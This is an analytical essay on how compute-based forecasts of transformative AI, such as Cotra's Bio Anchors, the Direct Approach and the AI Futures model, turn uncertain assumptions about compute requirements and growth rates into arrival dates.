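# How Untested Assumptions Move Compute-Based Forecasts of Transformative AI

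## How a compute-based forecast turns assumptions into a date

A compute-based forecast estimates the year in which some developer will be able to afford the computation needed to train an AI system with a stated ability. The target is most often transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters prefer a target that would be easier to recognise when it arrives, such as AI that can do all human cognitive work, or all the programming at an AI company.

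In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an early form of this method to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can, would arrive in 2010. He based the date on a comparison between computers and the number of operations a human brain performs each second, and later moved it to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar methods around 2000 and both predicted the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Ajeya Cotra gave the method its modern form in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her report, known as Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to *train* something like a brain, which is far more than it takes to run one.

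Developers make a modern AI system by training a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The network makes guesses about many examples, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to improve the next guess. So far, performance has improved in a fairly regular way as computation has increased, which is one reason to base a forecast on computation. Another is that computation is convenient to measure because it has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, mentions both reasons in its summary of Bio Anchors. It remains an assumption that anyone who can pay for the computation can also find the researchers, experiments and training tasks.

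A forecaster estimates how much computation transformative AI would take to train, then uses the size and growth rate of today's largest training runs to project the year when one will reach that amount. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky explains the Bio Anchors forecast in terms of cost. He estimated that in 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, more than all the wealth in the world. If AI companies can one day spend a trillion dollars on a single run, the cost has to fall about a millionfold before they can afford it.

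### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, while FLOP/s measures speed in FLOP per second. The H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, according to figures in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from Epoch AI. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, which three or four H100s could perform in a year if they ran constantly.

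An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. An increase from 10^23 to 10^25 is two orders of magnitude, and a tripling is about half of one.

Physical compute is the number of operations a training run performs. It depends on how much the developer spends, how much computation a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the physical compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. To account for this progress, forecasters multiply physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year and call the product effective compute. In a 2023 report published by Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the example of one FLOP performed with 2025 software being equivalent to ten FLOP performed with 2020 software.

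The training-compute requirement needs the same reference year. Bio Anchors estimates how much compute it would take to train TAI with 2020 algorithms, and counts later algorithmic improvements as additions to the supply. A forecaster could instead count only physical operations in the supply and lower the requirement as algorithms improve. Both methods give the same date, as long as the forecaster counts each improvement only once.

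### The crossing formula

Write C for the effective compute of today's largest training run, R for the requirement, and G for the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After t years the largest run has C × G^t, and the forecast date is the moment when that equals R. Taking logarithms to base ten of both sides gives

t = log(R/C) / log(G) = D / g

where D is the gap in orders of magnitude and g is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude. The essayist Scott Alexander, looking back on Bio Anchors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), calls finding the date "simple division", and so it is.

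Effective compute is the product of spending, computation per dollar, algorithmic gain and, in some models, the length of the run. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the growth rate g is the sum of the factors' growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude per year. Raising any one factor's yearly growth by a tenth of an order of magnitude therefore raises g by the same amount.

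If the requirement is one order of magnitude higher than the forecaster thought, D rises by one and the date slips by 1/g years, whether the event is five years off or fifty. The effect of an error in the growth rate g, however, is proportional to D. Two forecasters who use rates g1 and g2 for the same gap will differ by D × (1/g1 − 1/g2) years.

Alexander, for example, describes a distance of twelve orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35 FLOP, or about three trillion H100s running for a year with 2020 algorithms. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In a later comparison, John Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and put the growth at 10.7-fold a year. The table also includes a distance of four orders of magnitude to show how it affects the date.

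| Growth in effective compute per year | g (OOMs per year) | Years to cross 4 OOMs | Years to cross 12 OOMs | Cost of one extra OOM of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 0.56 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7x | 1.03 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 1.0 year |

The two growth rates give dates a little more than three years apart if compute has to grow by four orders of magnitude, and almost ten years apart if it has to grow by twelve. Getting a date ten years earlier with growth still at 3.6x would mean cutting the compute requirement by about 5.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 300,000.

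Alexander takes this to mean that the choice of biological comparison hardly mattered next to the growth rate. That seems right for the median of Cotra's blend, since her high and low guesses roughly cancel. It is less right for a reader who trusts only one of her estimates. The middle values of her three neural-network estimates run from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. At 3.6x growth a year, covering that range takes nine years, which is nearly as much as the whole dispute over growth moves the date.

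### Five models and their medians

The formula assumes a single known requirement and a constant growth rate. Published models drop both assumptions. If compute grew 3.6x a year from 2020, it would reach a requirement twelve orders of magnitude higher around 2042. The median in Bio Anchors is ten years later, 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

Much of that difference comes from slowing growth. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected a quick scale-up until 2025 and slower trends afterward, with spending on the largest run doubling every two years, the price of computation halving every two and a half, and algorithmic efficiency doubling every two to three. Together, those rates give growth of about 0.39 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year, so twelve orders of magnitude would take about 31 years. She also capped spending on a run at 1%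 of the largest country's GDP and assumed that prices would stop falling quickly after six orders of magnitude. For the compute requirement, she used a probability distribution that blends several guesses (the "anchors") tied to biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs while growing up.

Davidson's model keeps Cotra's distribution for the requirement but lets growth respond to AI itself. As AI takes over part of the research and part of the wider economy, software and chips improve faster and budgets grow faster. His median year for AGI is 2043, ten years before the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors. His main question, though, is how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His first estimate uses the crossing formula, dividing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude by average growth of 0.5 a year to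 get 8 years. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to about 12 years. Adding the help that partly capable AI gives to research and the economy then cut it to about 5. Both changes came from the growth rate, since the gap stayed at 4 orders of magnitude throughout.

The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, estimates the requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain. It uses these laws, the measured relation between computation and a language model's accuracy, to estimate how much training would make a model's scientific writing indistinguishable from an expert's. A simulation then draws a value for every uncertain input and calculates when algorithmic gain × spending × FLOP per dollar first exceeds the requirement. This is repeated many times, and the probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs that have crossed the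 requirement by then. The median is 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. Limits on growth should produce a lopsided spread like this, because in some runs spending and algorithms hit their ceilings before the product reaches the requirement, and the crossing then takes decades or does not happen this century.

*GATE*, the source of the chip figures above, uses the same method within a model of the whole economy, where an imagined planner decides how much to invest in chips, research and everything else. With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034, according to the AI Futures Model write-up.

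That last model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced in December 2025, forecasts a narrower event: the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The paper sets the requirement by extending the trend in the length of programming task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and guessing what length would be enough. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published separate medians. The model gives late 2030 with Lifland's settings and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Each then added time for what the model might be missing, which moved the dates to mid-2032 and 2030. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had shortened his forecast to mid-2028, and Lifland had shortened his by a similar amount.

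These medians (2052, 2043, 2029, 2034, 2030) do not all forecast the same event. Full automation of coding, for example, could come years before AI changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The forecasts are also not independent, because Davidson's model and *GATE* both take their distribution for the required compute from Bio Anchors. If that distribution is wrong, all three are wrong in the same direction.

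### Measured, extrapolated and judged inputs

The numbers that go into such a model differ in how much anyone can know about them.

Some inputs are measurements, mainly the computation used in past training runs, which sets C, the starting point. These measurements still involve some guesswork because companies do not always publish the details. For example, Epoch AI's starting figure of $61 million for the cost of the largest run in 2023 rests on what it describes as a tentative guess about GPT-4.

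Other assumptions are extrapolations of spending, chip prices and algorithms, which together make up g. Each has a past record, and the forecaster has to decide which stretch of it to extend, for how long, and where it will flatten. These choices can be badly wrong, but people can find out fairly soon. Crox showed with just five years of data that the growth rates in the early models were too low.

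The rest are judgments, including the requirement R and the rule that converts a quantity of compute into an ability to do work. In Bio Anchors, the requirement depends heavily on how much experience a model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. Cotra calls this her biggest source of uncertainty and thinks anything from one second to several years is plausible. The Direct Approach has a similarly uncertain input, the "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge must read than an ideal judge to tell a machine's writing from a person's. Epoch AI's staff set its value by an internal poll, with a median of 53 and a middle range from about 10 to 290.

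An input like this is untested in the sense that no available observation can confirm or refute its value. However, each time a developer completes a record-breaking training run and TAI does not follow, the lowest values for the requirement become less believable, and both Cotra and Epoch AI adjust their distributions for this. There is no comparable evidence against the highest values, and a requirement of 10^40 FLOP is compatible with every training run so far.

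An input to a forecast can be based on a published study and still depend in large part on judgment. Cotra started her estimate of algorithmic progress from a measured trend in image recognition, then slowed it because she thought progress towards something as broad as TAI would probably be harder. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she writes that there is "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment, and she expected many readers to change it.

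AI Futures also acknowledges that "only some of the parameter values in the model are grounded in empirical data" and calls the others intuitive guesses. One of those guesses is how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo says he does not know whether an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would be enough or whether the tasks would have to be a hundred years long.

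## How much training compute transformative AI would need

Cotra bases her estimate of the requirement on the human brain because it is the one system known to have general intelligence. For most of her anchors she uses one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the finished model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Training needs K × P^α data points, and H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

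### From the brain to a model

Cotra relied on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed, for which he consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy. The simplest calculation assumes that each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, fires about once a second and that imitating one firing takes about one FLOP. This gives 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that it takes more than 10^21. This input therefore has some basis in neuroscience, though he calls the science "very far from settled".

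Cotra then multiplied her estimate by ten, reasoning that engineers usually do worse than nature. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had informally compared machines with their natural counterparts and found that the machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra also compared existing AI systems with animals that have about as much computing power. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, uses roughly as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed to her about as impressive. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that he had no idea what this comparison meant.

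*How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* compares the two on a single task, learning from a few examples to tell images apart. A rough guess in discussion of the paper is that a transformative model would need a twentieth of the brain's computation, 200 times less than Cotra assumed. A smaller model also has fewer parameters and needs less data, so reducing the model's computation (F) by one order of magnitude reduces total training compute by nearly two. The factor of 200 therefore lowers the total by about four orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to seven years of growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, or four years at 10.7-fold.

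To estimate a model's number of parameters from its computation per second, Cotra used the ratio in existing networks, which perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. A model working at human pace would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. These ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her distribution on 3 × 10^14, which is a little below the number of synapses in the human brain and far above GPT-3's roughly 10^11 parameters.

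The amount of data comes from scaling laws that relate it to model size. Cotra's central values are about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for the exponent α, which gives roughly two data points per parameter for a model this large. Researchers had measured such laws only on far smaller models, and their results disagreed. A reader of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an investigation by a researcher at Epoch AI, calculated what the full range of published exponents would imply. An exponent of 0.3 would require about 10^7 data points, and one of 1.6 about 10^24. The researcher replied that many of these measurements were probably wrong and that he still thought it more likely than not that data grows in proportion to parameters, as the most careful study of language models had found.

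### Horizon length

Cotra's horizon length is the amount of experience a model must process in training before it is possible to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word has a horizon of about one word. Among human tasks, balancing a pole on one hand gives feedback within a second, while running a company may give it only after years.

If H is just under nine hours (32,000 seconds), the middle of her medium range, the formula gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Her median for medium horizons, which combines whole distributions instead of single values, is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A tenfold change in H changes either figure tenfold.

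Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of about 7,000 years. A model that could take over a wide range of jobs, or do the hardest parts of science, would have to pick up new skills about as fast as a person does. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such an efficient learning procedure by hand. They would probably have to train a model to be good at learning. Evolution did this for animals, but each attempt took a generation of months or years to test.

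She also gives several reasons the horizon could be much shorter. A human supervisor can reward steps that usually pay off later, as parents do when they reward children for doing homework. Long chains of reasoning consist of short steps, which a model can practise separately. The long-range part of a task may also be simple. OpenAI's Dota program had a horizon of about two minutes but beat people in games lasting twenty minutes, mostly because it was so good at close combat.

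Most real training would mix long and short horizons, so the average horizon depends on the mixture. If just 1% of the training needs feedback after a full year, the average is at least three and a half days. Cotra tried another rule that assigns a fixed fraction q of the data to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knows how to measure q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years. This increases the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth or five at 10.7-fold.

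There is some experimental evidence about the way H enters the formula. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied models that learn by trial and reward. In one experiment a network had to name handwritten digits, and the researchers changed how far ahead the training procedure looked when it gave credit for a reward, from 1 step to 256. The data requirement turned out to have two parts,

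data needed = a + b × h

where h is the horizon, a is the cost of learning the task with immediate feedback, and b × h grows with the horizon. Cotra's formula has only the growing part. When a is large, lengthening the horizon costs little at first, so multiplying a short-horizon estimate by H overstates the requirement. At long enough horizons the growing part dominates and her proportional rule comes back. Hilton and colleagues call the task a toy, and since the network gets a reward at every step, the experiment leaves out the difficulty of learning from rare rewards.

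*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a power law in training compute, and that performance can be predicted up to two orders of magnitude ahead. Its largest agent used 10^19 FLOP, more than fifteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon estimate.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reaches the "weak" conclusion that forecasters cannot, in practice, use horizon length to estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need. Horizon length is too hard to measure, and developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. The paper favours keeping Cotra's broad range of horizon lengths but leaning towards the short end, because so many long tasks have already turned out to be learnable through short ones.

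### The anchors and their weights

Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges, which give her three neural-network anchors: 1 second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. She calls these ranges "somewhat arbitrary".

The genome anchor uses the same formula but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched among short genetic recipes for brains, not among brains themselves. With a horizon of 1 to 32 years, the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Alexander objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours. Cotra's objection is better: a mouse genome is about the same size as a human one, so by this reasoning a model that learns new video games as fast as a person should have cost only a couple of million dollars to train in 2020, but nobody had trained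 one.

The other two anchors don't use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Babies are born with evolved abilities, and neural networks need far more experience than people do, so she raised the median by a factor of a thousand, a number she also calls somewhat arbitrary. She then excluded amounts of compute that developers could already afford, which moved the median to about 10^28.

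The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose brain performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of about 10^41 FLOP. She thought engineers could improve on evolution but did not adjust the figure for this, partly to make up for things she had not counted.

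The table shows how far each anchor would move the date if it replaced the medium-horizon one and growth stayed constant.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Change in date at 3.6x a year | Change in date at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 11.6 years earlier | 6.3 years earlier |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 6.3 years earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
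| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 1.8 years earlier | 1.0 year earlier |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | none | none |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 6.3 years later | 3.4 years later |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 11.7 years later | 6.3 years later |
| More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% | no TAI this century | no TAI this century |

Epoch AI's summary instead gives 10^32 and 10^37 as the short and long medians. Horizons grow a thousandfold from one range to the next, so successive medians should be about three orders of magnitude apart. Both sets of figures therefore look rounded.

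The combined distribution runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Crossing that range would take 47 years at the slower growth rate and 25 at the faster one. The weights are Cotra's judgment, and she says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She would also accept a weight of 25% for the last row, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well".

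### What averaging does to the errors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates. The anchors below it have 35% of the total weight, and everything above it, including the 10% for "more than any anchor predicts", also has 35%. The median of the blend is therefore close to the median of the medium-horizon estimate.

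The same thing happened when Alexander tried his own inputs in 2022. He gave the genome anchor no weight and the other five 20% each, which again left equal weight on both sides. His median still moved from 2052 to about 2065 because he also changed the assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms, some in opposite directions.

The claim fails for the rest of the forecast. Cotra's blend gives about an 8% chance of TAI by 2030 and a 22% chance that it does not arrive by 2100. Much of the early probability comes from the low anchors, so someone who wants to know whether TAI could come within ten years cannot discard them. The 10% she set aside makes up nearly half of that 22%, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors supply much of the rest.

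Cotra's anchors are rival theories of how much compute training requires, so she was right to keep the full spread of their estimates when she combined them. If the lifetime theory is right, the requirement is near 10^28, and the evolution estimate contains no useful information about it. The economist David Roodman's main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach. In response, a commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* raises the standard method for combining two independent, normally distributed estimates, which weights each by its precision and produces a combined estimate narrower than either. That method works well for noisy measurements of a single quantity, but it would wrongly narrow the range across rival theories. Even with the full spread kept, the median of the combined distribution can look far more stable than anyone's knowledge of the requirement.

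Averaging the anchors also cannot remove an error they share. All six, even the evolution anchor, which applies it to worms, depend on the same conversion from synapses to FLOP. If imitating one firing takes ten times as much computation as Carlsmith assumed, every anchor rises by at least one order of magnitude, and the neural-network anchors by almost two.

Alexander also uses recent evidence to rule out the short-horizon anchor. He notes that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and, according to METR, are close to doing tasks that take a day. He treats METR's task time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, as if it were horizon length. The two can differ, because a model can learn from feedback on every word and then complete a task that takes a person hours.

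*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple way this can happen. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 0.1%, about 690. The tasks it can complete become ten times longer with no change in how often training gives feedback. METR says in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that AGI will have an infinite time horizon. If that horizon were used as H in Cotra's formula, training AGI would require infinite compute.

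The confusion affects the forecast because it makes evidence for short horizons look like evidence against them. Removing the short-horizon anchor would raise the middle of the blended estimate towards the top of the medium-horizon estimate. But models that learned mostly from short feedback can now do long tasks, which is a reason to give short horizons more weight.

### Objections to the anchors

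Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the whole method. He thinks the computation that biology used is very weak evidence of what engineers will need, because they are looking for intelligence in a different way. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when space travel will arrive. He knows that the moon travels through space, so he measures it and forecasts spaceships for the year when ships will be as big as the moon. Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant before anyone reached the amount of computation it estimated. When pressed for a biological comparison, he placed the right one somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, according to a summary in the wiki page *Bio Anchors*. Those two are thirteen orders of magnitude apart in Cotra's figures.

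In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky replied that he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report but still found it useful for setting limits on the date. This is a reasonable defence, but of a much weaker claim than the 2052 median. Setting an upper limit requires only believing that some very large training run would work, however wasteful it is, since a better method would only bring the date forward. The median also depends on engineers being about as efficient as Cotra guessed, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that assumption.

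Looking back in 2026, Alexander finds that the new approach Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Models that spend more computation on answering a question arrived around 2024, but he thinks this change was too small to count. He also says Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

Jennifer Lin argues in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* that even the upper limit is in doubt, because there may be no affordable amount of computation that would make present architectures work. The brain may have a structure outside the set of algorithms researchers now explore, and nobody knows how to define a set that contains it and can be searched efficiently. Simulating evolution might not help, since the simulation's designers could leave out whatever made evolution's search succeed. One commenter disagreed with Lin but admitted not knowing how to answer her argument.

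Cotra offers a partial answer. AlphaStar's training used less computation than all animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. Engineers have therefore already far outdone evolution on some abilities, including recognising objects and controlling movement. She put the probability that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute would work at 80%. Scaling has mostly continued to improve results since, which makes Lin's worry about architectures less pressing but does not show that a simulation of evolution would have worked.

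*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects criticisms of what the evolution anchor leaves out. Cotra counts the computation inside animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. One estimate, based on thermodynamics, puts a simulation of the whole Earth at 10^45 FLOP, and another, based on tracking individual molecules, puts it at 10^60. Another criticism is that intelligent beings can only observe a history in which evolution produced them. If our ancestors were unusually lucky, a typical planet would need more attempts, and the compute requirement could be up to a million times higher.

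Raising the limit from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP adds 7 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 4 years at 10.7-fold. Raising it to 10^60 adds 34 and 18 years. Cotra replies that the environment should take much less compute to run than the model, and that an artificial environment could also give clearer feedback than nature does. That seems plausible for the molecules, since animals didn't have to notice them to become intelligent. A higher limit would hardly move her median, because the evolution anchor already lies far above the middle of the blend. It would matter more for forecasts that use 10^41 as a ceiling.

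### A requirement based on text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from this scaling law for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. The remaining error, L − E, measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing per token. An ideal judge trying to tell the two apart gets a little evidence from each token, so if the difference halves, the judge has to read twice as much.

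A forecaster can therefore choose a length of text and calculate how accurate a model must be before an ideal judge would need that much text to tell the model's writing from a human's. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that accuracy. Real readers are worse at this than the ideal judge, so Epoch AI also applies its slowdown factor. It chose scientific papers as the test because it assumed that cheap automated research would be transformative.

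A typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The length over which the imitation must hold up came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, and the middle 80% of their distribution runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That range covers about two orders of magnitude, compared with nine for Cotra's horizons, but it has a much larger effect on the compute estimate. If compute is divided optimally between model size and data, Epoch AI's central exponents (0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data) imply that L − E falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.15. A required length ten times longer means L − E must be ten times smaller, which takes about 10^6.5 times as much compute. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold longer horizon multiplies compute by only ten.

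The polled range of lengths alone spreads the requirement over about 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to achieve good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore shrinks each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30. The fraction is not based on any measurement. After this adjustment, the range of lengths still covers 9.5 orders of magnitude, or 17 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 9 years at 10.7-fold.

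The scaling law is the best-supported part of the calculation, although Epoch AI notes that it comes from models trained on internet text and may differ for scientific writing. Researchers could test the slowdown factor by giving trained readers human-written and machine-written papers and recording how much they read before they can tell which is which. This kind of experiment could not determine the required length, which depends on whether someone who can imitate a paper can also do the research behind it, and on how many pages of successful imitation would show that.

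## How fast physical computing power grows

The other half of the forecast is the supply of compute. Its physical part, which doesn't depend on better algorithms, is the product of three factors:

physical compute = dollars' worth of chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

A dollar's worth of H100 chips can perform about 10^18 FLOP in a year. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion and could perform 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at 40% of full speed the cluster would perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* gives about the same figure for the largest models of 2024, which developers trained on clusters of this size.

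Many forecasters instead start from the cost of a single training run. Using a chip for six months costs twice as much as using it for three, so this cost already accounts for the length of the run. Physical compute is then the cost multiplied by FLOP per dollar, and a forecaster who also multiplies by run length counts it twice.

### What Cotra assumed and what happened

Cotra forecast how much would be spent on the largest training runs. According to Astral Codex Ten, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the most expensive training run up to then, AlphaStar's, had cost over $1 million. Cotra expected a period of rapid spending growth to end with a $1 billion run by 2025. The table compares the growth rates she forecast for after 2025 with the measurements in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and in its separate study of how long training runs last.

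| Factor | Cotra's growth per year after 2025 | Epoch AI's measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.41x, up to 1% of GDP | 3.5x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32x | 1.49x since 2023 |
| Length of the run | included in spending | 1.4x since 2020, also included in spending |
| Physical compute | 1.87x | 5x since 2020 |

Two estimates of how fast training compute grows agree fairly well. Multiplying growth in spending (3.5x a year) by growth in FLOP per dollar (1.49x a year) gives about 5.2x a year. *Slowdown After 2028* compares GPT-4's 2022 cluster with one planned for 2026 and finds that the speed of the largest training systems grows 3.55x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to account for longer runs gives 5.0x a year.

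Cotra's forecast for 2025 was close. If prices halve every two and a half years from 2020, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and a $1 billion run performs 4 × 10^26. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Her forecast of physical compute therefore has to be judged on growth after 2025, when her rate drops to 1.87x a year. If compute instead keeps growing 5x a year until 2030, it will be two orders of magnitude above her forecast, a gap equal to about five and a half years of growth at her rates.

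The growth rate of 10.7x a year that Crox used for effective compute includes only 3.6x for physical compute, perhaps because he also considered companies' plans for the next few years. If physical compute grew 5x a year instead, effective compute would grow about 15x a year, and crossing twelve orders of magnitude would take ten years instead of twelve.

In a passage quoted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra calls these inputs "much more tentative and unstable than my hypothesis distributions" (her estimates of the computation required). Her price assumption was a compromise between two trends. Moore's law, the older trend in chip improvement, implied that computation per dollar would double every one to two years, but from 2008 to 2018 doubling took three to four years. She thought the recent trend was more informative but did not want to extend ten slow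 years over the next fifty. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's newest chip was much better than the one it replaced.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* finds these reasons weak and gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones are too optimistic. If prices halved every three and a half years instead, the supply would be about 0.9 orders of magnitude lower after 25 years. That would delay a forecast of 2050 by only about two years.

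So far prices have fallen at least as fast as Cotra assumed. One commenter on the essay had suggested that chips built for AI can improve faster than computers in general, which could explain this. But the 1.49x rate covers only a few years, in which performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chip rental prices can also rise when demand exceeds supply, as they did by about 30% in 2026.

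The essay mainly criticizes Cotra for using a single number for each of these inputs, which leaves her uncertainty about them out of her final distribution. Another commenter pointed out that including this uncertainty would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

### How long the growth can last

The untested part of the supply forecast is how long a trend will continue, which nobody can measure. Forecasters can, however, identify sources of growth that have to run out.

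Training run length is the clearest case. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and algorithms, or wait and use better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, a run that starts T years before the deadline has effective compute proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI uses growth of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware, which makes r about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. On current trends, runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in physical compute would then fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless developers add chips faster.

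The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the two largest developers start with 20% of the stock and these rates continue, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the stock does. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023.

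Producing chips faster would be expensive. The world was on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that once developers have no more chips to take over from other users, keeping up 4x growth would require more than doubling this spending every year, even with better chips.

Customers might pay for some of the growth in computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It calculates that if revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Either growth slows before then, or AI will have transformed the economy, which is more or less the event being forecast.

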